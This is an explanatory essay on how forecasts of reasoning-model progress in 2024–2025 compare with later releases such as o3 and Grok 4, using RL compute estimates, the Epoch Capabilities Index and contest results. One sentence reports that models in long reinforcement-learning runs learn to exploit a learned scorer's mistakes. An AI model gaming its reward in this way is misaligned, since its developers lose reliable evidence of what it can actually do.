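# How 2024–2025 predictions of reasoning-model progress compared with later frontier releases

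## Reasoning models and the measures of their progress

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI brought such models to wide attention with o1 in September 2024 and announced a stronger successor, o3, that December. Over the following year, developers and outside forecasters predicted how fast reasoning models would improve, and those predictions can now be compared with the releases of 2025 and 2026. One question is whether capability rose as fast as people expected. Another is how much capability improved with each tenfold increase in the computation used for reinforcement learning, the training stage that sets these models apart. The second question is harder to answer because most developers do not disclose how much computation that stage used.

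### The two stages of training

Training starts with pretraining, which adjusts the model's parameters to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large collection of text. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably work through hard problems. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains it to do so. The model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For reasoning models, the score usually comes from a verifiable reward, a check that a program can run without human judgement.

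*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the procedure in unusual detail. The Chinese lab applied RL directly to a pretrained model, producing an experimental model called R1-Zero. At each step, the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each. A program compared final answers in mathematics with the known ones and ran code against test cases. The procedure then scored each answer by taking its reward, subtracting the average reward for the 16 answers to that question, and dividing by their standard deviation.

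Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets a grade of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average, so every grade is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. RL therefore depends on people continuing to find or write problems that the model solves only some of the time.

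R1-Zero went through 10,400 such steps. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek chose not to use a second neural network to score the reasoning tasks, because models in long RL runs learn to exploit that network's mistakes. This preference for checkable answers affects which tasks models improve on. When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts in 2025, it found large gains on a mock AIME and hardly any on a creative-writing benchmark.

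### Training longer and thinking longer

Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer, and it increases when the model writes more tokens or makes several attempts. A developer can improve results by raising either RL compute or inference compute. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, showed that accuracy rose with both. Taking the most common of several sampled answers, which also uses more inference compute, raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%.

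The effects of reasoning training and longer thinking are hard to separate in practice, because RL itself teaches a model to write longer answers. Late in R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped at that step. It is unclear how much of the jump came from training and how much from the higher limit. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking, Epoch AI estimated that roughly half the improvement came from reasoning training and half from longer thinking. The estimate assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

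### Why steady gains need tenfold increases

The charts that developers publish usually put compute on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right is a tenfold increase. A straight line on such a chart is a log-linear relation:

score = a + b × log10(compute)

Here *a* is the score at one unit of compute, and *b* is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute, or the returns per order of magnitude. In a made-up example, a model has *a* = 40 and *b* = 10, with compute measured by its cost in millions of dollars.

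| RL spending | Score | Extra spending for the last 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1 million | 30 | – |
| $1 million | 40 | $0.9 million |
| $10 million | 50 | $9 million |
| $100 million | 60 | $90 million |
| $1 billion | 70 | $900 million |

Each row of the table adds ten points and costs ten times as much as the one before. In the first rows, the amounts are small enough that a large lab can afford several tenfold increases in a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this point in January 2025, in an essay that Epoch AI quotes: "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains."

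RL compute can grow faster than total training compute only until it makes up a large share of the total. After that, it can grow only as fast as the total, which Epoch AI put at about fourfold a year in 2025. In the invented example, a lab gains 30 points a year if it multiplies RL compute by ten every four months, but only 6 if it multiplies it by four each year, even though *b* is the same in both cases.

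A percentage score cannot follow a straight line for ever, because it stops at 100. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

The score R starts at R₀ and approaches a ceiling A. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B sets the curve's steepness. When fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, the curve closely predicted the next 50,000. The ceiling depended on the training recipe. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%, so a lab can gain a good deal from RL without spending more on it.

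*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that the straight line approximates the middle of the S-curve, before saturation sets in. The researchers trained small language models on chess games and then applied RL on chess puzzles. They found that *b*, the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, was larger for models with more pretraining data. The return on RL compute therefore depends on the underlying model, and it shrinks when a benchmark becomes too easy.

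Early data cannot show whether a run will follow a straight line or level off. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both shapes to the first 200 steps of two RL runs and could often barely tell them apart. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the run trained on mathematics and code bent toward a plateau. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning benchmarks than for mathematics. Both this test and Khatri's longest one extrapolated over about a doubling of compute, which is less than a third of an order of magnitude. Extrapolations across two or three orders of magnitude rest on much weaker evidence.

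### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Early models all score near zero on a hard benchmark, but a few years (or months) later new models all score near the maximum, and the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one scale, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same approach to data that Epoch AI keeps updating. The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different tests.

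Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. None of the three is observed directly, so a statistical procedure finds the values that best fit all the scores at once.

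ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful. A gain of ten points is half the distance between those two models, and when the index launched, five points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon described below, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. Scores can shift slightly whenever new results are added to the fit. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so a steady rise in the ECI over time is a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

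The ECI's main weakness is that it reduces capability to a single number. Ho and colleagues concede that capability has more than one dimension. Claude models, for example, did better than the researchers' fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and worse on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken. Developers can also train toward popular benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) warns that the index leans toward programming and mathematics, where RL is easiest to apply. A jump in the ECI may therefore overstate progress in other fields.

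### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by how long tasks take human experts. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured this way, at which it is expected to succeed half the time. It does not measure how long the model works, and models usually finish much faster than people.

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, contractors with experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity first attempt the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, and relies on estimates where it has no usable ones. Each model then tries every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling choices, gives the formula, which one can rewrite as:

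chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β is the steepness of the decline. A model with *h* = 4 hours and β = 1 has an 80% chance of succeeding at a one-hour task, 50% at a four-hour task, and 20% at a 16-hour task, so its 80% time horizon is one hour.

The measure is least reliable for the most capable models. The suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so when a model solves most of the long ones, there is little data to fix the upper part of its curve. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours, had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The choice of tasks alone often changes a result by a factor of two in either direction.

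The shape of the fitted curve also distorts horizon estimates. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. This is because occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the curve and move its midpoint toward longer tasks.

A horizon measured on software tasks also does not carry over to other work. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. METR also places more trust in the trend across many models than in any single measurement, because the measured horizons span several orders of magnitude and an error of a factor of two matters less to the trend.

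### Three kinds of prediction

"Reasoning models will improve quickly" can mean that capability will reach some level by a date, that developers will raise RL compute at some rate, or that each increase in compute will buy a certain amount of capability. A rough identity connects these claims:

gain per year ≈ (gain per tenfold increase in RL compute) × (tenfold increases per year) + gains from everything else

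A 20-point rise in a year could come from two tenfold increases in RL compute that each added 10 points, or from one that added 20. It could also come from better data, with little change in RL compute. A forecaster can therefore predict the date correctly while being wrong about what caused the rise.

Predictions that models will reach a given capability by a given date are the easiest to test, because benchmark results, ECI scores, time horizons and release dates are all public. The remaining difficulty is comparing models under similar conditions, above all with similar limits on inference compute.

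Predictions of compute growth are hard to test because developers disclose little about the compute they use. OpenAI's chart for o3 indicated about ten times the training compute of o1 but gave no absolute amount. Estimates vary even for DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimated that RL for the finished R1 model took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP (single arithmetic operations), or 20% of its pretraining compute, whereas Khatri and colleagues put the RL run for R1-Zero at 3.75%. These are different runs, but the gap shows how imprecisely outsiders know the size of the RL stage. It can't be inferred from high scores either. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning scored well, yet Epoch AI estimated that its RL compute was less than 0.01% of its pretraining compute, partly because it had first learned from reasoning written by another model.

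Returns on compute are the hardest to establish. The cleanest evidence is a curve from one training run, with the starting model, data and answer length held fixed. OpenAI published such curves for o1 and o3 without absolute units, and open experiments by Khatri, Shen and Cheng provide complete curves for much smaller models. Comparing successive commercial releases is a poor substitute because Epoch AI observes that developers increased RL, inference compute and the use of reasoning tokens within the same few months, around the time reasoning models arrived.

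Epoch AI estimated that, on several mathematics and science benchmarks, early reasoning models gained about as much as they would have from a tenfold increase in *pretraining* compute. This widely used estimate covers the whole switch to reasoning, including longer answers. It is easily confused with *b*, the gain from the next tenfold increase in RL, which it does not measure.

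## OpenAI's o1 and o3 and the claims built on them

The optimism of late 2024 and early 2025 drew heavily on two OpenAI charts that showed accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition continuing to rise as compute increased.

### The two training charts

OpenAI published the first chart with o1 in September 2024. One panel plotted the accuracy of o1's first answer against training compute, and the other against the compute used for thinking. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general-purpose model, solved about 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. When OpenAI drew 1,000 answers per problem from o1 and picked among them with a learned scoring function, the score rose to 93%, a 19-point gain from using more inference on the same model.

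OpenAI's own staff found the thinking panel more exciting than the training panel. In a talk transcribed as *九年內實現AGI?* (2025), OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts said that everyone who trains models knows the training curve. The thinking curve was new enough that the company printed it on T-shirts.

The other chart appeared in the livestream for o3's release in April 2025. It plotted o1 and o3 on the same compute axis, with the finished o3 at ten times the compute of o1. The presenters did not explain what the axis counted, but Epoch AI concluded that it was almost certainly RL compute alone. Its main evidence was the earliest version of o1 on the chart, which had about one ten-thousandth of o3's compute and already scored around 25% on AIME. If the axis included pretraining, a model with so little total training could hardly have solved an AIME problem, since even GPT-4o, fully pretrained, scored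 only 12%. OpenAI would also have had to train many versions of o1 and stop most of them early in pretraining, which makes little sense. If the axis counts only RL, the low points are models that had finished pretraining and received little RL.

This is good evidence that the axis leaves out pretraining, but weaker evidence about what the axis includes, because outsiders do not know how OpenAI measures the compute used in its reasoning training.

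The chart also allows a rough estimate of *b*, the gain from each tenfold increase, on this one benchmark. The earliest version of o1 had a thousandth of the finished model's RL compute. If the finished model scored close to its published 74%, accuracy rose by about 49 points over three tenfold increases, or 16 points for each. At that rate, two more tenfold increases would more than cover the remaining 26 points. At o3's launch, OpenAI (2025) reported that o4-mini, a smaller model released alongside it, scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME when it could run Python code. OpenAI warned readers not to compare that figure with scores achieved without tools, but a benchmark this close to its maximum could not show whether the trend continued.

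### The December announcement

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, three months after o1, and its researchers immediately drew conclusions from the short gap. Noam Brown wrote that OpenAI had "every reason to believe this trajectory will continue." Jason Wei wrote that the three months showed how fast progress would be with RL on chains of thought, and that this was "way faster" than pretraining, which had produced a new model every one to two years. Nat McAleese attributed o3 to further scaling of RL beyond o1. Zvi Mowshowitz's *o3, Oh My* (2024) collects these remarks and the first objections to them.

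The main objection, raised by the researcher known as Davidad, was that the two dates marked different stages of development, because OpenAI had announced o1 after safety testing and o3 before it. Mowshowitz put the real gap at four to five months. He also expected the next jump of that size to take substantially longer, unless o3 itself sped up the research. His reason was that part of the improvement came from spending over $1,000 to run o3 on a single task, an increase in spending that a developer cannot repeat many times.

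The release dates support the longer estimate. OpenAI released the full o1 in December 2024 and o3 four months later, in April 2025. o3 came out seven months after o1-preview, the early version of o1 that OpenAI released in September 2024.

Reasoning models have improved faster than pretraining did, as Wei's comparison suggested. Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models gained 14 ECI points a year from September 2024 to June 2026, against 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Progress a little more than twice as fast is a large change, but it is well short of the factor of four to eight implied by Wei's comparison of three months with one to two years.

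The December remarks also concerned a different o3 from the one customers received. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, tested the December preview and published the results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. The preview scored 75.7% within the contest's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. OpenAI had included 75% of the public training puzzles in its training data. When o3 came out in April, OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that it was a different model. The released model could process images, whereas the preview handled only text, and it ran under different compute constraints. According to The Decoder, it scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium.

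The two versions had different thinking budgets, which probably explains some of the drop, and the change of model may explain some too. The drop alone therefore does not show a loss of ability. In either case, the high December scores do not describe the model released in April, and only the April model's ECI score can be compared with o1's.

### Claims about compute and budgets

OpenAI made its scaling claim explicit with the April release, writing that large-scale RL showed the same "more compute = better performance" trend as the pretraining of its GPT models. The company had pushed "an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning" and still saw clear gains. The claim covers only the direction of the trend, so a gain of one point from each tenfold increase would satisfy it as well as a gain of twenty.

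Three months earlier, Dario Amodei had made the case in terms of money in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He was mainly arguing for limits on chip sales to China, but he also explained that raising RL spending from $0.1 million to $1 million could bring "huge gains" because the method was so new that every company was still spending little on it. Companies were now working quickly to raise that spending to "hundreds of millions and billions." Starting from $1 million, that means at least two further tenfold increases and perhaps more than three.

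He called the situation a "crossover point." For the time being, several companies could build a good reasoning model if they started from a strong pretrained model, because nobody had yet gone far along the curve. He expected this to end soon.

Amodei's low starting point for RL spending is credible, since Epoch AI independently estimated that the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1 cost about $1 million. The rest of his claim is harder to grade. He attached no benchmark to "huge gains," so his predicted rate of improvement cannot be checked, and he limited the claim to measurable tasks such as mathematics and coding competitions. Outsiders also cannot easily confirm when RL spending reached hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI was unsure whether his dollar figures described any actual model, and assumed that he was guessing about other companies from Anthropic's own data. It also thought that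 the rapid growth in RL compute could slow within about a year.

In another early-2025 essay, Epoch AI shared the developers' optimism, but for a narrower set of tasks. It contrasted the $1 million spent on RL for R1 with the tens of millions that leading labs often spent on pretraining, and predicted much better results as labs raised RL budgets by another few orders of magnitude. It expected the gains mainly on what it called "pure reasoning tasks," where the pretraining data already contains much of the relevant knowledge and a program or another model can easily check an answer. Mathematical proof fits this description well, because a proof assistant can verify each attempt and a model can produce many attempts in parallel.

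Video editing is poorly suited to this approach. Manuals explain the software, but hardly any text explains what makes one cut better than another, and a person has to spend time judging each attempt. The essay therefore predicted that agents able to do office work on a computer would arrive significantly later than excellent mathematical reasoners, and that reasoning models would not automate all of AI research in the next few years.

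Unlike the developers, Epoch AI attached a probability and a definition to its main forecast. It gave a roughly 3 in 5 chance that an AI would surpass top human mathematicians at proving arbitrary theorems by the end of 2027. The AI would have 30 days to prove or disprove each statement and would need a higher success rate than any individual mathematician given the same time.

### Altman's claim about competitive programming

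At the University of Tokyo in early 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that RL had produced results on many benchmarks that OpenAI would once have expected only from GPT-6. He added that the method improves only some abilities. He also said that each whole GPT number had stood for roughly a hundredfold increase in compute. Taken literally, this makes the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 a 10,000-fold increase. Epoch AI later estimated a factor of only about 10 for early reasoning models, with about 100 at the top of its range. Altman may have had stronger unreleased models in mind, but the gap is very wide.

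The second claim is much easier to test. Altman said that OpenAI's first reasoning model had ranked about 1,000,000th among the world's competitive programmers, that a later one had reached the top 10,000, and that o3 was 175th. He said an internal model was then ranked around 50th, and "maybe we'll hit number one by the end of this year."

The rank of 175th came from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests and rates entrants on a scale like that of chess. OpenAI had reported a rating of 808 for GPT-4o and 1,673 for o1. The December preview of o3 reached 2,727, above the 2,469 of a median gold medallist at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the leading contest for high-school students.

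OpenAI's systems entered three major contests in 2025. The first was the heuristic division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July, where contestants spend ten hours improving their solution to an open-ended problem. OpenAI's model led for much of the day and finished second. The winner was Przemysław Dębiak, a former OpenAI employee, as heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) reported. OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to compete in AtCoder's algorithmic division, which has problems with exact solutions, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

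At the IOI that summer, an OpenAI system reached the gold-medal level, but five of the 330 human contestants finished ahead of it.

The best result came in September at the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where university teams compete. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems within the five-hour limit, which would have earned first place (The Decoder, 2025). No human team solved more than 11. GPT-5 produced 11 of OpenAI's solutions, and an experimental model produced the last. An OpenAI researcher confirmed that the models could run code but had no internet access (Willison, 2025). Google's entry solved 10 problems, enough for second place among the university teams. According to *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025), the organisers confirmed that entry's solutions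 but did not examine the system behind them.

The evidence that OpenAI was number one in competitive programming by the end of the year is mixed. It beat every student team at the ICPC, but not the strongest individuals at AtCoder or the IOI. On Codeforces, the basis for Altman's figure for o3, The Algorithmic Bridge estimated after the ICPC that at least a few dozen people still ranked above the top AI models. A Sakana AI agent later beat 804 people in another AtCoder heuristic contest, using about $1,300 of compute, but it combined several frontier models, so the win was not OpenAI's.

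The clear victory came in July 2026, when OpenAI's system won both divisions of the AtCoder finals. It solved all five algorithmic problems and scored 8,300 points, against the best human's 4,300. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that the team could not have solved most of those problems six months earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). The problems were unusually hard, including two that no human solved, so his remark does not prove that people were still ahead in January. Altman's "maybe" was probably about half a year early, which is a small miss for a forecast that a model would climb from 175th in the world to first.

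These contests are weak evidence of the return on RL compute, because the entrants could also use a lot of compute for inference. At the 2024 IOI, OpenAI's entry, a version of o1 with extra training in programming, scored 213 points with the permitted 50 submissions per problem, close to the median contestant. The same model scored 362 when allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, which was above the gold-medal threshold. The 2025 ICPC system was an ensemble of models, and the 2026 AtCoder system included software for scaling up compute during the contest.

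### The return on o3's tenfold increase

The ECI gives a broader measure of the step from o1 to o3 than any single contest. Epoch AI, using data from September 2026, gives these scores for the two models and for two non-reasoning models that may have served as their starting points:

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129.36 | 125.03–131.22 |
| GPT-4.1 | 137.54 | 134.65–139.02 |
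| o1 | 142.67 | 140.92–143.72 |
| o3 | 147.06 | 145.34–148.51 |

o1 scored 142.67 and o3 scored 147.06, a gain of 4.39 points. OpenAI reported a tenfold increase in compute, so the gain is about 4.4 points per order of magnitude. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the gain lies roughly between 2.4 and 6.7 points. It took four months, a rate of 13 points a year, so the tenfold increase coincided with progress at about the usual rate for reasoning models.

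The step from GPT-4o to o1 added 13.3 points, three times as much as the later step. This doesn't necessarily mean returns fell steeply, because the earlier step covered much more than one tenfold increase in RL compute. On OpenAI's chart, the earliest version of o1 had a thousandth of the finished model's RL compute, so the step covered at least three tenfold increases and added at most 4.4 points for each. That matches a constant gain per tenfold increase, but the match is weak evidence because the first step also includes the one-off benefit of teaching a model to think at length.

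The 4.4 points are best treated as an upper bound on the contribution of RL compute, assuming that the other changes between o1 and o3 improved performance. The best documented of these changes is in inference, as OpenAI described tenfold increases in both training compute and inference-time reasoning. If the gain divides evenly between training and longer thinking, as Epoch AI estimated for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, RL accounts for only 2.2 of the 4.4 points. Nobody has shown that the same split applies to o3, and Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, read OpenAI's charts as showing a much weaker return from RL than from inference.

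The underlying pretrained model may also have changed. Epoch AI considers it very possible that OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 scores 8.2 points higher than GPT-4o, nearly twice the gain from o1 to o3. The gains from a better base model and more RL may overlap, since both can teach some of the same skills, but a difference that large could account for much of the improvement. However, the research firm SemiAnalysis states in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. If SemiAnalysis is right, this objection fails, but the one about inference remains.

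OpenAI also changed the tasks it trained the model on. It used RL to teach o3 when and how to use tools such as web search and Python, and o3 could work with images in its chain of thought. Better training problems could have raised the score without any extra compute. The system card for o3 and o4-mini gives little evidence on this, since it describes the training data only as "diverse datasets" from public and partner sources.

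## Grok 4 and its reported tenfold increase in reinforcement learning

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, twelve weeks after o3. It reported using about ten times as much RL compute as for Grok 3, and apparently left pretraining compute unchanged. That makes Grok 4 the nearest thing to a public test of what a large increase in RL buys. It matched o3 without passing it, and people still disagree about why.

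### What xAI said and left out

xAI's launch post, *Grok 4* (2025), describes reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, its 200,000-GPU cluster. The run used "over an order of magnitude more compute than had been used previously," and performance rose smoothly throughout. xAI also reported that new infrastructure and algorithms made its training six times as compute-efficient, and that it had expanded its verifiable training data from mainly mathematics and code to many more domains.

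The opening slide of the launch livestream showed the comparison as a bar chart. Grok 3 and Grok 4 had equal bars for pretraining, and Grok 4's RL bar was as tall as its pretraining bar. Nathan Lambert (2025) pointed out in *xAI's Grok 4* that the vertical axis had no labels and advised readers not to treat the chart as precise.

The bars could have measured either FLOP or GPU-hours. During RL, a model spends much of its time generating answers one token at a time, which uses chips far less efficiently than pretraining does, so equal GPU-hours could mean several times fewer FLOP for RL. xAI's prices give a rough idea of the gap. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that the company charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Grok 4.

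The speakers also used different baselines. Musk said that Grok 4 had taken 100 times as much training as Grok 2, with a tenfold increase at each generation, while co-founder Jimmy Ba claimed ten times more RL compute than any rival model, as R&D World reported. The Information interpreted the claim as ten times the RL compute of Grok 3. If Grok 4 used as much compute for RL as for pretraining, and Grok 3 used the same pretraining compute but a tenth of the RL compute, total training compute rose from 1.1 units to 2, a factor of about 1.8. Musk's hundredfold figure makes sense only as a tenfold increase in pretraining multiplied by a later tenfold increase in RL. Ba's comparison is harder to accept because rivals had not published their RL compute.

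Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total for Grok 3 and 5.0 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, though it calls the Grok 4 figure speculative. If both models used the same amount of pretraining compute, about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of Grok 4's total went to RL. That is less than half of the pretraining compute, as expected if the bars counted GPU-hours, but about 250 times Epoch AI's estimate of the RL compute for DeepSeek-R1.

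Epoch AI separately estimated that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, but warned that xAI's statements were often vague. If half the money went to RL, xAI spent roughly $245 million on it. That would mean at least one company had reached the hundreds of millions of dollars that Amodei predicted in January.

xAI published no model card at launch and did not disclose the architecture, training methods or datasets. It also left unclear how the sixfold efficiency gain relates to the tenfold increase. If the gain came on top, the run was worth about 60 times the earlier compute at the old efficiency. If the tenfold figure already included it, the physical increase was less than twofold. The launch post's wording favours the first reading.

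### Benchmark results and their conditions

xAI launched two versions. Grok 4 is a single model, while Grok 4 Heavy runs several copies in parallel and has them compare their work before answering. Musk said that Heavy used roughly ten times as much inference compute, according to the transcript in Metacast's *Elon Musk’s Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025). The day after the launch, Willison, in *Grok 4*, could not tell which version had produced the published scores.

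| Benchmark | xAI's result | Conditions | Independent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | about 25% | Grok 4, no tools | 24% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | about 40% | Grok 4, with tools | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text-only questions | 50.7% | Heavy, with tools | – |
| GPQA Diamond | 88.9% | best launch figure | 88% |
| AIME 2025 | 100% | Heavy | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 15.9% | Grok 4 | ARC Prize confirmed it |

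Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, written by nearly 1,000 experts in more than 100 disciplines, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis independently measured Grok 4's score at 24%, which agrees with xAI's own figure for the same conditions. xAI's headline score was 50.7%. Tools added about 15 points and Heavy about another 10, so roughly half of the headline score came from software and inference compute.

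xAI's only curve from within the training run also came from this benchmark. Accuracy without tools rose from single digits to about 25% as RL compute increased. The compute axis had no units, so outsiders cannot work out the gain from each tenfold increase in compute.

Grok 4's gain on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, depends on which model it is compared with. Epoch AI's *Grok-3 mini* lists 68% for Grok 3 and 76% for the smaller Grok 3 mini. Mindplex's *Grok 4 unveiled by xAI* gives 88% for Grok 4. That is 12 to 20 points above its predecessors, but only about 1.6 points above the best rival at launch, which scored 86.4%.

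Grok 4 had its clearest lead on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the ARC-AGI puzzles. ARC Prize tested it on a private set of puzzles shortly before the livestream, and it scored 15.9%, nearly double the 8.6% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Both Grok 3 models had scored 0%. Mowshowitz suspected that xAI had trained with this benchmark in mind, because the score was out of line with the rest of Grok 4's performance, but he had no direct evidence.

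### Epoch AI's study of its mathematics

xAI paid Epoch AI to examine Grok 4's mathematical ability, and Epoch AI kept editorial control. The resulting study, Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, is the most detailed outside test of the model, and it covers the subject where RL on checkable answers should work best.

Epoch AI combined three high-school competitions, for a total of 105 problems. Grok 4 scored 88%, about three problems ahead of the previous leaders, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, which scored 85%. There was little room for a larger lead, since models had already solved all but four of the problems. The scores xAI reported on two of the competitions, AIME and HMMT, matched those of MathArena, an independent tester, to within statistical error.

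The study did object to xAI's AIME and HMMT results with Python, because contestants are meant to solve these problems by hand. One AIME problem asks how many triples of whole numbers up to 729 have cubes that sum to a multiple of 2,187. A short program can count them, but without one Grok 4 found the answer in only 2 of 100 attempts.

Grok 4's advantage lay in long calculations. It was the first model in MathArena's evaluations to solve a problem about the chance that a random line crosses opposite sides of a hexagon. The official solution builds up from triangles and rectangles, but Grok 4 described every possible line with four coordinates and worked through a quadruple integral.

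Grok 4's results on proofs were mixed. xAI reported that Grok 4 Heavy scored 61.9% on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, but its own staff graded the answers. Epoch AI examined the solutions to the two hardest problems and found errors in both. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), MathArena used outside graders and let each model choose the best of 32 attempts at a problem. Grok 4 scored 12%, largely because it often gave an answer without a proof. A short prompt that xAI had used in training raised the score to 21%, but no proof earned more than 3 of 7 points. Unreleased systems from Google and OpenAI scored the equivalent of 83%.

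Grok 4 also scored 12% and 14% in two runs on FrontierMath, a private set of math problems, the hardest of which are at research level. This was better than every other model Epoch AI had tested except o4-mini. Grok 4 solved six problems that none of the others had.

Epoch AI concluded that xAI's additional reinforcement learning (RL) produced "a clear—but incremental—step forward." It added that scaling today's RL to frontier levels of compute does not immediately produce a system that can do a mathematician's job.

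### The return on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI allows a broader comparison than mathematics alone. Epoch AI gives these scores:

| Model | Release in Epoch AI's data | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | April 2025 | 139.07 | 136.44–140.28 |
| Grok 3 mini | June 2025 | 141.04 | 138.50–142.77 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.06 | 145.34–148.51 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 146.91 | 145.27–148.54 |

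Grok 4 scored 7.8 points higher than Grok 3 and 5.9 points higher than Grok 3 mini. If the errors are independent, the first gain is roughly between 5.8 and 10.9 points and the second between 3.5 and 8.9. Both gains are substantial, but Grok 4 was still effectively tied with o3, scoring 0.15 points lower.

Both results hold because Grok 3 started well behind the frontier. When it became available to developers, it was more than six points below Epoch AI's trend line for the best reasoning models, which was then at about 145.5. By July the line had reached 149.0, and Grok 4 was two points below it. xAI had closed most of the gap but had not advanced the frontier. The index has no score for Grok 4 Heavy, which might have done better.

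Neither Grok 3 nor Grok 3 mini is the right baseline for measuring the return on RL. Epoch AI lists the Grok 3 model it scored as "grok-3-beta." Notebookcheck reported at Grok 3's launch that "Grok 3 beta" was the non-reasoning model and that xAI called the reasoning version "Grok 3 beta (Think)." The GPQA scores are consistent with this, since the smaller Grok 3 mini, which Epoch AI ran as a reasoning model, beat the full-size Grok 3. The mismatch is easy to miss because Epoch AI counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model in its trend analysis.

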